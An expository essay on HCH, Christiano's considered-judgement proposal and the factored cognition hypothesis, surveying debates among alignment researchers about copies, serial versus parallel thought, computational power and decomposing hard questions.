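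If the designer picks training questions at random from all possible files, nearly all of them will be gibberish. Predict could then be right about 99.999% of the files and still be wrong about every meaningful question. Also, someone who flipped 100,000 coins and found that they spelled out a sensible question about scientific method would suspect that something was wrong, and might not answer as they usually would.

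The training questions should therefore resemble the ones people ask J, so Christiano also uses Predict to generate them. In each round of training, Predict generates a question and the person answers it with J's help. The designer then records two things in the log. The first is a 0 followed by the question and its answer. The second is a 1, which signals that Predict should produce a question, followed by a random one of the questions the person asked J along the way. Predict learns from these entries both what people ask J and how they would answer.

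The construction still needs a predictor that can anticipate several days of a person's work. Christiano was optimistic about using weaker predictors to approximate considered judgement, but expected this to require many new ideas.

### HCH

In 2016 Christiano gave a simpler version of the same idea. In it, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he could use the machine. When Hugh uses it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this process "Humans Consulting HCH", or HCH.

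HCH satisfies the same kind of equation as considered judgement, which is a complete set of answers that are consistent with one another. HCH is easier to picture because it is a tree, with Hugh at the top, the copies of himself that he consults on the next level, and the copies they consult on the level below that.

A tree can also be limited in size. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the organisation Ought, describes a tree in which each person has 15 minutes and the whole tree can make at most n calls. A person who asks a copy a sub-question decides how much of their remaining budget the copy may use, and copies with no budget have to answer unaided. To multiply 351 by 5,019, for example, a person could ask copies for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then add the results to 5,019 to get 1,761,669. HCH is the limiting case, in which n has no bound.

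On circular questions, a limited tree avoids the choice between fixed points, but one more round of consultation could change its answer. Suppose Hugh is asked whether his own answer will be "no", and each copy passes the question down. The bottom copy has nobody to consult and guesses "no". The copy above it therefore says "yes", the next one up says "no", and so on, so Hugh's answer depends on whether the tree has an odd or even number of levels.

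Nobody can build a perfect imitation of Hugh, so Christiano also defined versions that use a particular algorithm. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. For a reinforcement learning algorithm A, max-HCHᴬ is A's output when A is used to maximise the evaluation given by a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ. In another version, a prediction market forecasts what the person will say.

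HCHᴾ is different from P's prediction of HCH. Nobody could correct P's prediction of HCH, because HCH is an endless tree that nobody can observe. HCHᴾ predicts a real person who is using the current HCHᴾ, and the designer can compare the prediction with what that person says. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of Christiano's text, makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning. A system that maximised the score HCH itself would give seems much more likely to act well than max-HCHᴬ, but nobody can supply HCH's scores for training.

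These versions cannot be more capable than the algorithms they use. Christiano guessed that max-HCHᴬ could match its algorithm and that HCHᴾ probably could not. He also saw a tension between capability and faithfulness to the person. If Hugh is more guarded about the answers he receives, he will get less use out of them, but the result is more likely to reflect his interests. Christiano still thought HCH was the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, although the Arbital version also calls it a pretty problematic model.

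### Strong HCH

In the original version of HCH, which some writers now call weak HCH, each copy returns one answer and disappears. If the answer is unclear, Hugh has to ask a new copy, who knows nothing about the first exchange except what Hugh writes into the new question. In strong HCH, copies can remember what has happened and receive further messages.

Ought builds up to this using pointers, which are labels that stand for something without showing it. A person with 15 minutes cannot read a list of a million items, but they can receive a pointer to the list, open small parts of it and pass other parts on unopened. They could then organise the sorting of the list without reading it all.

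Strong HCH also has pointers to copies of Hugh. When Hugh creates a copy, he receives a label for it, @1. When he sends @1 a message, he gets back a reply and a new label, @2, for the copy as it is after that exchange. He can continue the conversation by writing to @2, or write to @1 again to reach the copy as it was before the exchange. He can also include these labels in his messages, so that one copy can consult another that has already worked on the problem.

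Consultation is much more like a conversation in strong HCH than in weak HCH. An engineer might ask a copy of herself whether a bridge can carry a certain load, and hear that it can if the steel is sound. To find out what happens if the steel is not sound, she would have to give a new copy the whole problem in weak HCH, whereas in strong HCH she can ask the copy who did the calculation.

Real people cannot be copied this way, because nobody can save a person's state of mind and restart it twice. Ought suggests giving each new message to a different worker, along with a written record of the exchange so far, and accepting the loss of anything the previous worker did not write down.

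Even as an ideal, strong HCH has a drawback. A copy that keeps its memory through thousands of messages starts to resemble one person thinking for a very long time. Unless there is a limit on how long each copy can continue, the worries about boredom, resentment and changing values in the 2012 proposal apply here too.

### Three readings of HCH

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, argues that people who disagree about HCH are often asking different questions about it. He points out that HCH cannot be a scientific explanation, because there are no enlightened judgements in the world to compare it with. He proposes three other ways to interpret HCH.

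HCH can be treated as a philosophical abstraction meant to capture what people mean by enlightened judgement. It passes the test if it is simple and fits their clearest intuitions, for example that such a judgement should draw on many perspectives and should not change without new information. Shimi uses an argument by Joe Collman, originally about debate, to show how HCH could fail this test. Suppose someone asks Hugh, an altruist, a minor question, and he realises that he could use his answer to pass on a cure for a cancer. He may well do so, because the cure is worth far more than an answer to the question, but an enlightened judgement about a question should presumably answer it.

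HCH can also be read as an intermediate alignment scheme, less abstract than a definition of what people want but less concrete than a training method. People who read it this way assume that HCH's answers would be good, and ask how closely a machine could approximate them and what resources that would take. Shimi contrasts HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option and knew themselves well enough to catch their own biases. Yudkowsky's proposal describes a target but not how to build a system that aims at it. HCH has a structure of people, questions and copies that a designer can try to imitate on a small scale.

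The two proposals also idealise people differently. Coherent extrapolated volition supplies the facts people are missing, but Hugh has to work with the evidence he can get. Coherent extrapolated volition is about what people want collectively, while HCH extends one person's judgement, so somebody has to choose that person. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* favours coherent extrapolated volition over Christiano's 2012 proposal partly because it seems more democratic, and the same reason would apply to HCH.

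Finally, researchers can treat HCH as a model of computation. They replace Hugh with something they can define mathematically, such as any algorithm that runs in a reasonable amount of time, and ask which problems the tree could solve. They can prove theorems about this, but those theorems don't show that Hugh would be wise. Similarly, an experiment in which people divide up a task badly is evidence about how hard HCH is to approximate, but much weaker evidence about whether HCH is the right target.

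### Can the person in HCH learn?

Abram Demski, another alignment theorist, uses the computational reading to compare HCH with logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Logical induction works like a market in which computer programs bet on claims and the prices are the probabilities. The prices count as rational if no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

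To put HCH in the same terms, Demski models Hugh's machine as a reflective oracle. Such an oracle answers questions about whether a program that uses the same oracle will produce a given output with at least a given probability, as *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* explains. Questions about exact probabilities could bring back the case with no fixed point, so the oracle may answer randomly when the probability exactly equals the threshold. Proving that such an oracle exists requires a more general theorem than Brouwer's, and *Bounded oracle induction* identifies this as Kakutani's theorem.

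An unrestricted reflective oracle is too powerful to represent Hugh's machine, because he could use it to learn the result of any computation, however long, and so become logically omniscient. Limiting each program's running time is not enough to solve this. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a program that allows more time for each new call to the oracle, and so can eventually simulate anything. Demski therefore limits both the time each program can run and the total size of the tree of calls. HCH is then a simulated person who uses a bounded oracle only to consult simulations of themselves.

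Logical induction can use the same kind of oracle. Each trader is then a strategy for answering questions with the oracle's help. Some strategies mostly accept the current market price, and others work everything out from scratch. Strategies that did well gain influence when feedback arrives about the right answers. HCH has no equivalent of this feedback process, because Hugh is the same person at the same moment in every part of the tree. Demski describes HCH as a freeze-frame of logical induction, in which the whole tree counts as one moment of thought.

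He also points out that a logical inductor provably trusts its future opinions more than its present ones, which is one way to make precise the idea that further thought improves judgement. There is no such theorem for HCH, and letting HCH consult HCH produces HCH again.

One reply to Demski was that HCH represents deliberation and logical induction represents trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, but it optimises for an external measure of success, and strategies with their own aims can gain influence along the way. Deliberation can keep to the person's preferences, but nobody can be sure it works. Demski thought the distinction was partly right but hard to make precise, since someone who is deliberating should also give more weight to ideas that have worked well.

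Demski does not know how to start with a particular person and use logical induction to define what they would think after more reflection. This is a serious gap, because idealised judgement has to be that person's own. HCH does start with a particular person, Hugh, but he never gets better at his part. In the few days he has, he can ask his copies how to approach a subject and read their advice, but he cannot spend ten years becoming good at it.

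## Can many short stretches of thought replace one unlimited one?

Ten years of thought can mean many separate tasks that take ten years in total, or one long development in which each step depends on the step before. The first kind is parallel, so the tasks can be done at the same time, and the second is serial. Checking a 300-page book for spelling mistakes is parallel work, because 300 people could take a page each. Writing a novel is mostly serial, because what happens in chapter nine depends on how chapter eight turned out.

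Idealised judgement requires both broad inquiry and long chains of argument. Someone who wanted to know whether a city should build trams would look into hundreds of questions, from soil to fares, and some of them would lead to a long series of objections and replies. In HCH each person thinks only for a short time, so any long chain of argument has to be made of short stretches of thought joined together.

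### A tree with an hour for each copy

Suppose each copy has one hour and can ask ten sub-questions, and the tree has six levels below the top. The person at the top consults 10 copies, who consult 100, and so on down to 1,000,000 at the bottom. The total is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 hours,

or about 127 years of non-stop thought. But if every copy sends out all ten questions at once, the longest chain from top to bottom has only seven people in it, with an hour each. The tree holds more thinking than anyone could do in a lifetime, yet no line of thought in it is longer than a working day.

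Each extra level of the tree multiplies the total thinking time by ten but adds only one hour to the longest chain. With eight levels below the top, the copies would do more than 12,000 years of thinking, but the longest chain would last only nine hours. A tree of this shape therefore provides a lot of parallel thought but very little serial thought.

The copies can get longer chains by asking their questions one at a time. If the person at the top reads the first answer before writing the second question, the work on the second question can build on the work on the first. If every copy does this, all 127 years of thought could form one sequence. But each copy still thinks for at most an hour, and only questions and answers pass from one copy to another.

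Depth may also take more training to build than width. In a comment on Christiano's HCH post on the forum LessWrong, a reader constructs the endless tree from finite ones. A prediction algorithm first learns to imitate a person who has no help. It then learns to imitate the process one level up, and so on, with a new round of training for each level. The endless tree is the limit of this sequence, which nobody could reach because it would take infinitely many rounds. On this scheme, each extra level requires another round of training, while more width only requires more calls to an existing model.

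### Passing a line of thought on in writing

Christiano gets long serial computations out of short stretches of thought by storing the intermediate results in the questions. To find the result of any computation that needs at most a gigabyte of memory, a person can carry out one step and then ask a copy of themselves for the result of the rest.

For example, a person might want to know how many steps it takes to get from 27 to 1 if each step halves an even number, or triples an odd number and adds one. Nobody knows a general shortcut for questions like this, so the person has to go through the steps. The first copy receives "27, no steps so far" and asks the next copy about "82, one step so far". That copy asks about "41, two steps so far". The 112th copy receives "1, 111 steps so far" and answers "111", and the others pass the answer back up the line. Each copy does at most one step of arithmetic.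 About 88 million copies working one after another, with an hour each, could do 10,000 years of serial work this way.

The next copy in this puzzle needs only the two numbers, but most thinking can't be summarised so briefly. Christiano allows a gigabyte for each question, which is about 170 million words of plain text. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take more than a year without sleep, so the hour limits each copy far more than the size of the file does. Suppose a copy spends 40 minutes reading the note she inherits and 15 minutes revising it for her successor. That leaves five minutes for new thought, so 10,000 years of new thought would take about a billion copies instead of 88 million. If the note grew as the inquiry went on, reading it would eventually take the whole hour and progress would stop. To avoid this, the copies would have to organise the file so that each could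 open the part she needed and ask other copies about the rest.

Some of what people learn is hard to put into notes. A radiologist who has looked at 50,000 X-rays sees a fracture at a glance, but she could not write instructions that would let a beginner do the same an hour later. The copies would have to replace her skill with a slower method, perhaps comparing each small patch of the image with every labelled image on file. This would be impractical in a hospital, but an ideal with unlimited copies allows it. It is an open question whether every skill has such a slow replacement.

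Hunches can be written down, but they lose much of their value when passed on. A mathematician who has spent a month on a proof may feel that the third step will not work before she can say why. She can write "I doubt the third step", but a successor who has not spent that month on the proof cannot tell how much weight to give the doubt. Copies of a reasoner working in turn could record how often such doubts proved right, which would help with the kinds that come up often.

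A slow change of outlook is the hardest thing to pass on in a note. Someone who spends years reading about prisons may come to see punishment differently without being able to name an argument that changed her mind. In HCH, every copy begins its hour with the original person's starting outlook. If a note reports a different outlook without giving reasons the copy accepts, the copy will probably disregard it.

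This loss can be useful. Thirty years with one subject can make someone wiser about it or only cynical, and the two can feel much the same from the inside. In HCH, the only changes that carry over are those the person can defend in writing to a rested version of herself. The others disappear, along with any boredom or resentment. This makes HCH more conservative than one long life. The note can still drift because each copy rewrites it a little, as Bartlett's folk tale drifted when readers retold it. Keeping the earlier versions would make the drift easier to notice.

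### Is the tree like one person thinking for 10,000 years?

In 2021, several alignment researchers argued about this in the comments on an online forum post by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra had proposed that researchers practise supervising AI models that already know more about some task than their supervisors. Rohin Shah described iterated amplification, a training method meant to approximate HCH, as if it gave one person more time. When someone objected that it adds people rather than time, he agreed that he had been speaking loosely. He still hoped that 2^100 copies of a business owner could draft a contract at least as well as a business owner who was already an expert.

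John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, asked where people had got the idea that HCH has the same benefits as a person thinking for a long time. He saw no reason to expect this.

Cotra answered with the example of buying a house. She would be open to hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood would have dozens of relevant features, such as safety, price and walkability. Given enough time, she would go through the neighbourhoods one by one and choose the best. She could instead have an army of clones each examine one feature of one neighbourhood. Other clones would combine these reports into an overall judgement of each neighbourhood, and others would compare the neighbourhoods in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.

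Suppose there are 300 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and 30 features to check in each neighbourhood. The clones then make 270,000 checks, 9,000 overall judgements and 8,999 comparisons. At an hour each, these tasks add up to about 33 years of work, but the longest chain takes only 16 hours, because it consists of one check, one overall judgement and the tournament's 14 rounds of comparisons.

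The example works because the task is almost entirely parallel. But it leaves out how someone who really spent 33 years looking at neighbourhoods would learn what she wanted. After the first fifty, she might realise that quiet mattered more to her than price. The clones all start with her original priorities, so she would have to ask separately how those might change and then run the search again. The tournament also assumes that her preferences are consistent. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner depends on which two are compared first.

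Wentworth replied that Cotra was assuming problems factor, meaning they divide into parts that people can handle separately. Cotra agreed, and said the assumption mattered most for judging how good an AI system's proposed action is. Whether such judgments can be divided this way is a separate dispute.

Christiano confirmed that he had the comparison in mind. He wrote that if all goes well, one can think of HCH as a person thinking for a long time, but nobody knows whether all will go well. He added that it is not really clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and that HCH is one way to define the phrase. People who use the phrase also tend to assume that the long thinker stays aligned with the original person. HCH does not guarantee this, and Christiano pointed out that letting a person live for 10,000 years would not guarantee it either.

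Shimi traced the idea to Christiano's early posts on considered judgement and HCH, but treated it as a separate question whether HCH gives the answer that long thought would. Coherent extrapolated volition can be defined as the answer that long thought would give, but someone has to argue that HCH gives the same answer.

Shah then gave up the literal comparison. He said it would be enough for safety if a large team of copies of a non-expert could together be as capable as an expert, and that the idea of a team mimicking one long thinker was mostly a way to make this seem plausible. Wentworth found that more sensible. He said that the talk of long thinking had wrongly suggested that HCH was structurally equivalent to a person who thinks for a long time. HCH seemed to him more like an infinite bureaucracy, in which everyone has underlings and nobody thinks for long. Cotra said she knew this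 and had meant only that HCH might bring the same benefits as a long thinker within a larger alignment scheme.

By the end, the participants disagreed much less than it had seemed, but Shah's weaker claim is about capability, unlike the original one. People can test it by comparing the team's contract with the expert's and seeing which holds up in court. Idealised judgement is about what a particular person would conclude, and there is no expert's answer to compare on a question such as how to treat animals. A team could match an expert on every contract and still reach moral conclusions that that person would have rejected after a long life of thought.

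A defender of HCH can respond, as Christiano in effect did, that the 10,000-year thinker was never a well-defined standard. Such a person might be wise, mad or no longer recognisably the same person, so if their answer differed from HCH's, the difference would not show which was wrong. This reply is fair, but it means that trust in HCH has to rest on how its copies reason, not on its supposed likeness to a wise person with plenty of time to think.

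### Many copies and persuasive messages

Wentworth's picture of a bureaucracy suggests how many people thinking briefly could do worse than one person thinking for a long time. In a later discussion, he imagined a copy far down the tree who ignores her task and instead reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, with an argument attached. If the argument is convincing, the copy above passes it on, whether or not it is true. In a very large tree this will happen many times, and the messages that reach the top will be the ones that people find hardest not to pass on. This may happen even if every copy means well. Christiano had considered an extreme version of this problem, an answer that causes anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever question they are working on. He thought that such a complete failure was unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions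 directly, but that subtler effects could spread from question to question.

Wei Dai, who has written on alignment for many years, doubted that the faults of human organisations carry over to HCH. Economists attribute most of those faults to people in an organisation wanting different things. For example, employees exaggerate their contributions, and buyers and sellers hide what they would accept. Copies of one person have the same values, and their labour is free and unlimited, so they can do even tedious checking.

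Wentworth answered that conflicting aims are only part of the difficulty. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house early in the covid pandemic, where the residents trusted one another but spent hours every week negotiating over which risks each could take. Nobody was cheating, but it was hard for one person to know what a walk with a friend was worth to another. They solved this by charging a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection that someone brought home.

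Copies of the same person would start the hour understanding one another better than housemates do. But after 50 minutes on different sub-questions, each would know things the others do not and have ten minutes to explain them. One person thinking for a long time would not have to explain her findings to anyone, but she might forget some of them.

### The four-year-old

Christiano's optimism about considered judgement rests on strategies that a person could use once they had access to their own considered answers, not on a resemblance to a long life. They could examine every possible design for a spacecraft, so that finding the best one would only require reliably telling which of two is better. They could also ask which methods suit a question, which considerations they have overlooked, and what is wrong with the method they have chosen. He expected that a person who worked through every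 candidate theory and every consideration in unlimited detail could arrive at something as good as contemporary physics.

He then raises the objection that a four-year-old could go through the same procedure, and her considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction. An adult who had a few seconds for each question instead of a few days would not do well either. So a smarter version of ourselves might conclude that the process was fine but we were not smart enough to carry it out.

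Christiano replies with the universality conjecture. A reasoner is universal if they are capable enough that, with more time and more copies of themselves, they could reach anything a better reasoner could. He thinks there is a good chance that adults with a few days are above this threshold and that the four-year-old is below it. Adults know to ask "How should I approach this question?", and a few days is enough time to use the answer. He finds the threshold fairly clear in chess, where the child would play terribly even with the help of her own considered judgement, while an adult who worked backwards from finished games would probably play perfectly.

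Error correction may also create a threshold. Christiano compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts, which works only if a correcting step removes more errors than it introduces. Suppose a person answers a type of yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If three copies answer it and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and further rounds of voting can make the error rate as low as one likes. But if the person is wrong 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 65% of the time, and more voting will raise the error rate further. A small difference in ability around the 50% mark can therefore determine whether voting reduces errors or increases them.

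Identical copies do not make independent mistakes, however. If a badly worded question misleads one copy, it will mislead the others too. To avoid this, they would have to approach the question in different ways, and even that cannot correct an error that all the approaches share. Exhaustive search makes such errors more dangerous. If a person looks through a million bad designs and would mistake one in 10,000 for an excellent one, about a hundred of them will pass. Christiano acknowledges that a search like this may turn up a very persuasive but inaccurate answer. He hopes that people could avoid this by scrutinising their own reasoning in extremely fine detail.

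It is much easier to believe that many short stretches of thought can replace one unlimited one in chess than in political economy. A chess player can look at the board and see that the game is over, so her reasoning ends in something she cannot easily get wrong. Reasoning about political economy ends in judgements about what is fair or what people will put up with, and some better reasoner may surpass adults at these judgements as much as adults surpass a four-year-old. Adults would not notice that they fall short, since the four-year-old does not notice it either.

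Christiano accepts that if there is no such threshold, the child's failure is strong evidence that we would fail too. He thinks considered judgement might still be good enough, because it would at least be much wiser than we are now. That may be enough for his purposes, since he would be content with a machine good enough to help design a better one. This claim is weaker than the one he makes for universality, and more believable.

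### What the tree can compute

When researchers treat HCH as a model of computation, they usually replace the person with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, has worked out how powerful the tree is under this assumption. Its power depends on how deep it goes and on whether the copies can use pointers, which are labels that stand for something without showing it.

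The first case is a tree whose depth is also polynomial in the length of the question. For example, two players take turns setting 100 switches, and then a simple rule decides who has won. To find out whether the first player can force a win, the person asks two copies about the next switch, one for each setting. On the first player's turn, a yes from either copy is enough, and on the second player's turn, both have to say yes. The tree is only 101 levels deep, but it has 2^100 copies at the bottom, as many as in Shah's team of business owners.

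Games like this are among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The computer may need an enormous amount of time, but it can examine one branch after another and reuse the same memory, so it only has to store the branch it is on. For the same reason, a tree of polynomial depth can't solve anything outside PSPACE. Debate can also solve the problems in this class, by a related argument.

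HCH proper has no depth limit, which gives it more power. Suppose a computer runs for 2^n steps and fills up to 2^n memory cells. Its whole state is far too large to write into a question, but a copy can ask what a single cell i contains at step t. The answer depends only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier, so the person answering asks copies about those three cells, applies the machine's rule and replies. The questions stay short because a number as large as 2^n has only about n binary digits. Each chain of questions ends at step 0, where the original problem gives the cells' contents.

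HCH can therefore solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. It can solve no others, provided that no question leads back to itself. There are only exponentially many questions of polynomial length, so a computer with exponential time could fill in a table of all the answers.

Strong HCH removes this last limit. A copy can hold one symbol and a pointer to another copy, who holds the next symbol and a further pointer, so a short message can represent a record of any length. Strong HCH can therefore solve every problem that an ordinary computer could solve given enough time and memory, a class that computer scientists call R. It cannot solve problems that no computer can, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop.

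These theorems represent the person as an algorithm that gets more time for longer questions and never makes mistakes. A real copy has an hour however long the question is. A computation of 2^50 steps, carried out one step per sitting, would need about 10^15 sittings in a row. Someone who made one mistake per billion sittings would make more than a million mistakes, and an error in one cell can spread to neighbouring cells at every later step.

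The theorems also prove only that a suitable strategy exists, not that the person would think of it. To play her part in the exponential-time computation, a copy only has to subtract one from a number and look up three symbols in a chart. A bright seven-year-old could do that, so a tree of careful seven-year-olds with the right chart would have the same computational power as a tree of economists. We still wouldn't trust the children to set a country's economic policy. The theorems therefore cannot show which reasoners are universal in Christiano's sense, because the adult differs from the child mostly in the ability to choose what to compute.

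Even an adult who followed someone else's chart would not necessarily be using her own judgement. With enough copies, she could simulate a wiser person's brain, cell by cell, and find out what that person would say about trams. She would have accepted all the arithmetic without accepting any of the wiser person's argument. The conclusion counts as her own only if she finds sub-questions whose answers she understands and would accept as settling the matter.

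## Do hard questions break into parts a person can judge?

Decomposing a question means replacing it with easier sub-questions whose answers are enough to answer it. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can decompose any hard question, and then its sub-questions, until each piece is small enough for one person to judge in a short sitting.

The weaker version of the hypothesis is that a good decomposition exists, and the stronger version is that the person who has to answer the question can also find it. Rafael Harth, who analysed the hypothesis in a series of online posts, illustrates the difference with the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof is easy once someone thinks to ask how to make a new prime out of any finite list of primes, but many people who had never seen the proof would not think to ask that.

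HCH needs the stronger version, because each copy starts out not knowing the answer and has to work out what to ask. In debate, a debater who already knows the answer chooses how to divide it up, so if the debaters are able enough, a good decomposition only has to exist. Harth describes an idealised debate as HCH plus an oracle that tells every copy the best way to divide her question.

He also warns against thinking of decomposition mainly as a way to make AI systems more capable, since developers have more direct ways to do that. Its purpose is to let a person check the answer to a question, so that training rewards answers the person has grounds to accept.

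### Statements, explanations and difficulty

Harth's model gives each statement s in a set a number d(s), which measures how hard it is for a particular person to verify that s is true. "There are infinitely many primes" is easy to understand but hard to verify, so its d is high. The scale is arbitrary, so he sets d to 1 for the hardest statement the person can verify.

An explanation of s is a list of other statements, together with the statement that they imply s. Anyone who rejects s must therefore reject something in its explanation. Harth gives the implication its own difficulty, like any other statement.

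In his idealised debate, a proponent gives an answer and an explanation of it. An opponent points to one statement in the explanation. The proponent then either explains that statement further or stops. When she stops, the judge tries to verify it. The proponent wins if the judge succeeds, and loses if the judge is unsure.

Here is a small example, with made-up difficulties:

| | Statement | Difficulty |
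|---|---|---|
| A | No finite list contains every prime | 5 |
| B | If you multiply the primes on a list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1 | 0.6 |
| C | Every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor | 1.5 |
| D | B and C imply A | 0.8 |
| E | A whole number above 1 that is not prime is the product of two smaller whole numbers above 1 | 0.3 |
| F | A sequence of whole numbers above 1 cannot keep getting smaller for ever | 0.2 |
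| G | E and F imply C | 0.7 |

The proponent claims A and explains it with B, C and D. If the opponent points to B or D, the proponent stops, because the judge can verify either one. If the opponent points to C, the proponent explains it with E, F and G, all of which the judge can verify. The hardest statement the judge might have to verify is D, at 0.8, so the proponent wins whatever the opponent does.

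There may be other ways to explain A. Suppose one of them uses more advanced mathematics and leads to a statement of difficulty 3 that nobody can break down further. The opponent would steer the debate there, so the proponent avoids that explanation. In general, the proponent chooses the tree of explanations whose hardest end point is as easy as possible, and she wins if

min over trees T of (max over end points s of T of d(s)) ≤ 1.

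Harth proves that this condition is equivalent to a simpler one. A collection starts with every statement the judge can verify directly. Each round then adds every statement that has an explanation made up entirely of statements already in the collection. C joins in the first round and A in the second. An honest proponent can win with exactly the answers that eventually join the collection. The simpler condition describes what idealised debate can do and doesn't refer to the debaters, but the result assumes they are as powerful as possible. A weaker proponent might miss the best explanation, and a weaker opponent might fail to point to the hardest statement.

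The result covers only honest proponents. For dishonest ones, Harth assumes that every explanation of a false statement contains at least one false statement. The opponent can then point to a falsehood at every stage, so a dishonest proponent can win only by ending on a false statement that looks plainly true. This requires an opponent who can always find the falsehood. Obfuscated arguments are a serious obstacle because they hide the falsehood among many plausible steps.

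Harth concluded that he could not formalise HCH in the same way, because the person both divides the question and does the checking. He offered only a crude model, in which the person can examine only some of the possible explanations. Suppose a question has 10,000 possible explanations, only one of which is easy enough to use. If the person can examine 100 at random, she has a 1% chance of finding it. With a million possible explanations, her chance is 0.01%. A sufficiently powerful debater would find it in both cases.

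A large enough tree of copies could try every explanation. Harth excludes this because a trained AI system has to imitate the tree, and he thinks no system could imitate a search that large. Rohin Shah was not convinced. If every copy consults two others, a tree with 99 levels below the top contains about 2^100 people, or 10^30. With perfect training, 99 rounds would be enough to approximate it, and he guessed that imperfect training might require 100 times as many. Even 2^100 people could not try everything. With 50 options at each step, there are about 10^34 possible 20-step arguments, so the copies would still need some sense of which options were promising.

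### The step nobody divides

Debate and HCH both end with a step that one person has to do in their head. In debate, the judge has to verify the last statement, which the proponent has chosen not to explain further. In HCH, each copy has to combine the answers she receives into her own answer, as Cotra's house-buying clones do when they turn thirty reports on a neighbourhood into one verdict.

Harth suggests judging HCH by how hard a question is for someone who already has correct answers to any slightly easier questions. If a person can always manage this step, even for very hard questions, then correct answers at the bottom of the tree lead to correct answers at the top. Otherwise, at some level a copy of the human fails even though every copy below her answered correctly.

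The final step is easier when the sub-questions have short answers. A player who studies a chess position for an hour forms dozens of impressions that she could not easily summarise. But the answer to "How good is it to move the bishop to e5?" may be just "It loses quickly", and she can use that without knowing the analysis behind it.

Harth compares this to a software project of 900,000 lines that divides cleanly into three parts. Each team writes 300,000 lines and needs only a short description of how its part connects to the other two. If the parts depended on one another in hundreds of places, each team would have to understand most of the project. Some questions about a tram system separate cleanly from the rest, such as whether the soil can bear the weight of the tracks, but the kind of city the residents want affects where the lines should go, what the fares should be and whether to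 build trams at all.

### Insights that arrive whole

On a podcast, Shah called flashes of intuition like Srinivasa Ramanujan's the hard cases for factored cognition. Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician, often gave answers without being able to say how he had found them. A friend once read him a puzzle about a street where the house numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan immediately replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that gave every solution. He said that he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem, and then asked himself which one.

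*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan*, an online discussion, distinguishes checking results like Ramanujan's from producing them. Other mathematicians have checked most of his claims by ordinary step-by-step proof, so a judge in a debate could plausibly do so too. This does not show that a tree of people reasoning step by step would have thought of the claims.

One participant replied that the street puzzle is less mysterious than it sounds. If there are n houses and the special one is number x, the formula for adding up consecutive numbers gives x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 turns this into

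(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1,

an example of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. The smallest solution with more than one house is house 6 on a street of 8, since 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 = 7 + 8. A later solution is house 204 on a street of 288. The participant thought an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation within a minute, and that someone who had worked with continued fractions as much as Ramanujan would make the connection at once.

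Another famous story may have a similar explanation. When the mathematician G. H. Hardy arrived in taxi number 1729, Ramanujan told him that 1729 was the smallest number expressible as a sum of two cubes in two different ways. Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, says Ramanujan had written this fact down years earlier. Berndt believes Ramanujan worked out every result step by step.

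Harth replies differently in *Intuition*, arguing that all thinking resembles Ramanujan's. Most people know that 8 × 5 is 40 without being aware of any calculation, and they can catch a ball without knowing how they predict where it will land. They call a result intuitive only if it seems impressive and they cannot explain it afterwards. Someone who feels sure of a conjecture and proves it two minutes later will cite the proof from then on, even though they were sure before they had it.

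Harth uses the term "cognitive primitives" for the tasks a person's mind completes in what feels like a single step. People can't divide their own primitives into smaller steps because they can't observe how these work. HCH therefore has to use the primitives the person already has or help them develop new ones. But an expert's primitives, such as a radiologist's ability to spot fractures, can take far more practice to develop than any copy has time for.

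This makes Ramanujan less exceptional, but it extends the objection to every expert. A tree of copies of a skilled mathematician would have primitives that a tree of beginners lacked. The beginners could try to work out how the expert's mind operates and reproduce its results by explicit reasoning. Christiano has assumed that HCH could understand any calculation it could carry out, with only modest extra effort. Another participant in the discussion of Ramanujan doubted this, because understanding a tangled process may require new theory, which could take far more effort than running the process.

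### A mind as a meeting

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the brain works, objects that thinking isn't organised like a tree of reports. He thinks a mind contains a huge number of small processes that stay idle until something they recognise comes up. For example, a programmer may believe that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac computers. This rough rule serves her well because other knowledge comes to mind when she meets an exception, such as a file path or a menu.

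Byrnes compares this to a meeting. Normally, you sit quietly until a colleague suggests something you tried last week without success, and then you speak up. In factored cognition, you present a report and leave, so if your knowledge becomes relevant half an hour later, you are not there to mention it. Byrnes was cautiously pessimistic about factored cognition for this reason. Harth agreed that the problem was real but did not agree that it was insoluble.

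Strong HCH partly solves this problem, because copies keep their memories and others can contact them again. But someone has to know which copy to contact, whereas the colleague in the meeting speaks up without being asked. The tree could send every new idea to every copy. With 1,000 copies and 1,000 ideas, this would take a million checks, which is feasible for an ideal with unlimited labour. Each message would still need enough detail for a copy to notice a conflict with something she had learned.

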